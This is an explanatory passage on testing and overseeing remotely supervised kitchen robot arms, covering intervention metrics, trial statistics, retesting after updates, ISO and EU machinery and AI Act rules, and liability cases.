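| Response time | A fast response may come from someone who hasn't looked at the scene |
| Workload | It may be low because the operator has stopped paying attention |

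Testers have to define these measures before they start. A missed call, for example, is a case in which the robot needed help but did not call the operator early enough to get it. Someone has to review the recordings to count missed calls, because the robot's log has no entry for a call it never made.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. If an operator answers nine calls in three seconds each and never answers the tenth, the average response time for answered calls is still three seconds. The share of calls answered correctly within the time limit is a more useful measure, and here it is at most 90%.

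### When interventions become less frequent

If an operator intervenes half as often as before, the robot may have improved or the operator may have stopped noticing problems. The log can look the same in both cases. These invented figures are for 1,000 tasks a month:

| | First month | Later, with a better robot | Later, with a less attentive operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that needed help | 100 | 50 | 100 |
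| Tasks that needed help and got it | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Tasks that needed help and did not get it | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| Needless interventions | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Interventions in the log | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The two cases differ in the 950 tasks without an intervention. Five of these needed help with the better robot, compared with 55 when the operator was less attentive. A reviewer who watches 100 randomly chosen recordings of these tasks would usually find one missed problem or none with the better robot, and about six with the less attentive operator. The reviewer should not know which month a recording comes from.

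Testers can also measure the operator and the robot separately. If each month's training includes a comparable set of recorded failures and operators begin to notice fewer of them, their attention or skill has declined. If the robot succeeds more often without help on a fixed set of tasks in a mock kitchen, it has improved. Both may change at once, and the number of interventions can also fall because that month's tasks were easier.

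### How many trials are enough

Suppose an arm completes 300 independent trials without a harmful event. If the true probability of harm is p per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n

| Trials without a harmful event | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
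| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Three hundred trials without harm show, with 95% confidence, that a kitchen arm causes harm in less than about 1% of tasks. At 20 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean harm about once every five days, so this result justifies more testing but not leaving the arm unsupervised with a family. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without harm, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each. If one harmful event occurs along the way, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

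The arm also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of harm is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without harm. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Developers can also pass a safety test by repeating it. Suppose that after each harmful event, they make a repair that doesn't help and start a new series of 300 trials. An arm that causes harm in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing any one series, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The test report should therefore include every series, even those that failed.

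The calculation assumes independent trials, but if ten operators do 30 trials each, one operator's bad habit can affect 30 results. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between trials by the same person. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 4%.

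Testing dangerous situations directly can save a lot of time. Suppose a metal bowl is on the counter in one task out of 100. If testers run 300 trials with a metal bowl on the counter, and the bowl never ends up in a running microwave, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% of those tasks. That is 1 in 10,000 of all tasks, a bound that would take 30,000 trials if testers sampled from all tasks. But the result covers only this hazard, and it depends on how accurately testers estimate how often metal bowls appear and how closely the test bowls resemble real ones.

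Research studies usually have few participants. Of the 195 papers in Hagenow and colleagues' survey, 41 had fewer than two, which usually meant an informal demonstration or no user test. Studies with more than two participants had a median of ten. Small studies often used experts, such as surgeons, who may not represent ordinary users.

Ten participants can be enough to show that one control method is much faster than another, especially if everyone tries both, but they are too few to reliably reveal uncommon operator errors. If one operator in ten misreads the screen in a dangerous way, a study of ten people has a 35% chance of including no such operator. Combining small studies is also difficult, because many use their own measures and the field has no common benchmark.

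### Restrictions at the start and tests after changes

The arm could begin with plastic bowls only, at reduced speed, with one operator for each arm and someone in the kitchen who can press stop. After a set number of tasks without a problem, the company can remove one restriction. If it removes several at once and something goes wrong, the cause will be harder to find. Hundreds of successful tasks with plastic bowls are little evidence of how the arm will handle glass, so each new stage needs its own trials.

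Every later change can invalidate some of the earlier results:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New planner model or prompt | The threshold for asking questions and the plan checks |
| New or retrained VLA | The monitor's threshold, the fault tests and the handovers |
| New task or type of object | The hazard list, the question and monitor thresholds, and the safety limits |
| New site or camera | Blind spots, network delay, stopping distances and both thresholds |
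| New operator or screen | Response times, accuracy of answers and detection of recorded failures |

A company that retrains its VLA on corrections every week needs weekly tests. It can automate the tests that use recordings or simulation, but someone still has to run a shorter set on a real arm. If the planner is a language model that another company hosts, the kitchen's owner should ask for a fixed version and regularly rerun saved instructions to catch unannounced changes.

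A threshold can also become wrong even if nobody has knowingly changed anything, for example when the kitchen has new dishes. Suppose the threshold for asking questions is meant to keep the right option on the list in 85% of cases. Someone reviews 50 recent cases, including ones in which the robot did not ask, and finds the right option on the list in only 36. If the threshold still worked, a result that low would occur about 1% of the time, so the designers should recalibrate it.

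Updates should go to a few robots first, because a fault in the software affects every robot that runs it. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after a software glitch made cars ignore road closure signs, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026).

### Standards for robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, this was the first major revision since 2011, and it makes explicit the safety function requirements that the old text only implied. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) adds that the standard now includes requirements for robots that work alongside people.

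The part of ISO (2025) for robot makers has clauses on stopping distance, monitored standstill, cybersecurity and a single point of control. The last matters when both an on-site and a remote operator could steer the arm. None of the clause headings mentions machine learning, so a learned policy gets no special treatment there, and the safety functions have to work whatever it commands.

The standard excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a kitchen arm in a home. ISO 25874, which would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, was still a working draft in January 2026.

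ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for humanoids and other robots that must actively keep their balance, was a committee draft under review in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. According to ISO, the draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes robots whose travel speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, but it appears to cover robots that sometimes steer themselves. The standard would not apply to an arm bolted to a counter, because the arm doesn't have to balance.

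### The European Union's rules

TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no period in which makers can choose between the old and new rules. Machines already on the market by then can stay under the old rules. Which law applies is clearer for an arm in a workplace kitchen than for one in a home, because the regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU laws cover. The maker of a home arm therefore has to find out first which law applies.

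For machines with what the regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy, the European Union sets several requirements that affect the learned parts:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. "Any kitchen chore" would be a weak definition of a task.
- Neither the machine nor the operator may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine learns. Corrections may therefore retrain the VLA but not raise the force limit.
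- Software that provides a safety function must allow the recording of data on its safety decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. Records of safety software versions and of interventions in the system must be available for five years.

In January 2026, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the five-year record-keeping rule and other cybersecurity rules because they did not expect the matching standards until late 2026, according to CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026).

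Under the regulation, makers must also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A design that depends on someone watching an arm for a whole shift fits that rule badly. Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it is going to do and why in a way the operator can understand. The operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone before starting the arm. If the remote camera can't show the whole area, the system must keep the arm from starting while someone is there. If that isn't possible, it must give a warning and allow the person enough time to leave or keep the arm from starting.

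The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight. Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. This duty was due to apply to AI in machinery from August 2027. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

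A maker should need one assessment instead of two, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that how much protection remains will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on operators apply.

Even in 2028 the oversight duty may not cover every arm that a language model helps to control. AI in a machine generally counts as high-risk under these rules only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. If ordinary software provides all the safety functions, the arm may not need such an assessment.

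### Why certifiers prefer a simple safety function

Certifiers can test a speed limit by commanding the arm to move too fast and checking that it stops. They can also list the ways the limit could fail, such as a broken sensor or a stuck relay, and require a second channel that catches those faults. There is no comparable list for a learned monitor, which may miss a failure because of something as minor as a reflection on a bowl.

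Safety functions on machines often must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years on one machine. Engineers can calculate the rate for simple electronics from the known failure rates of the parts, but they can't do this for a neural network, because its errors depend on the images from its camera.

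The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behavior. Makers of ordinary sensors that detect people can certify their own products if they fully apply official standards that cover all the requirements.

It is disputed whether a model that no longer learns after installation counts as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because its unpredictability comes from training and remains when training stops. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that it does not. A maker can avoid the question by giving the safety function to a separate device that contains no learned model. That device also stays the same when the VLA changes, so it needs less retesting.

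A speed limiter can't recognize a metal bowl, so the arm still needs learned monitors for such dangers. Nvidia is developing layered safety software for humanoids in which one system can override another that misreads a situation, according to Business Report. Layers help less if they share a weakness. A monitor that misses 10% of failures and an operator who misses 25% would together miss only 2.5% if their errors were independent, but if both rely on the same camera and it freezes, they may miss everything. A useful acceptance test is to switch off every learned monitor and check that the arm still can't strike or crush anyone with dangerous force.

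### Who is held responsible

In July 2026 a parking attendant sued Starship Technologies, claiming that one of its food delivery robots knocked her down at Arizona State University in 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). She was 73 at the time, according to the police report cited in *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026). Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026) also reports that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a robot allegedly hit him. Both are unproven accusations against companies rather than an individual operator.

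The clearest verdict on shared control comes from a car case. In August 2025, a Miami jury awarded $329 million in damages, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, Legal 500 reports. The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car and could have taken over, and a third on Tesla for the system's faults.

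By 9 December 2026, EU member states must adopt rules that extend strict product liability to software and AI. To get compensation under these rules, an injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Remote operation makes responsibility harder to trace. Hong Kong barrister Albert Luk warns in The Standard's *More than a paw* that an anonymous operator could control a robot from another country, which would make an investigation nearly impossible. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, using 1X's NEO as its example, says buyers in the United States might claim that a company did not warn them well enough about remote operators.

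Companies can settle some questions of liability before an accident. Mondaq's *Who Is Liable When Robots Fail?*, which covers Swiss law, recommends contracts that specify acceptance criteria, change procedures and tamper-proof logs. For the kitchen arm, the log should record who had control, which software versions were running, what the operator saw and how old the image was. If a glass falls while the operator is steering from a frozen image, investigators need that record to avoid blaming the operator for something the screen didn't show.
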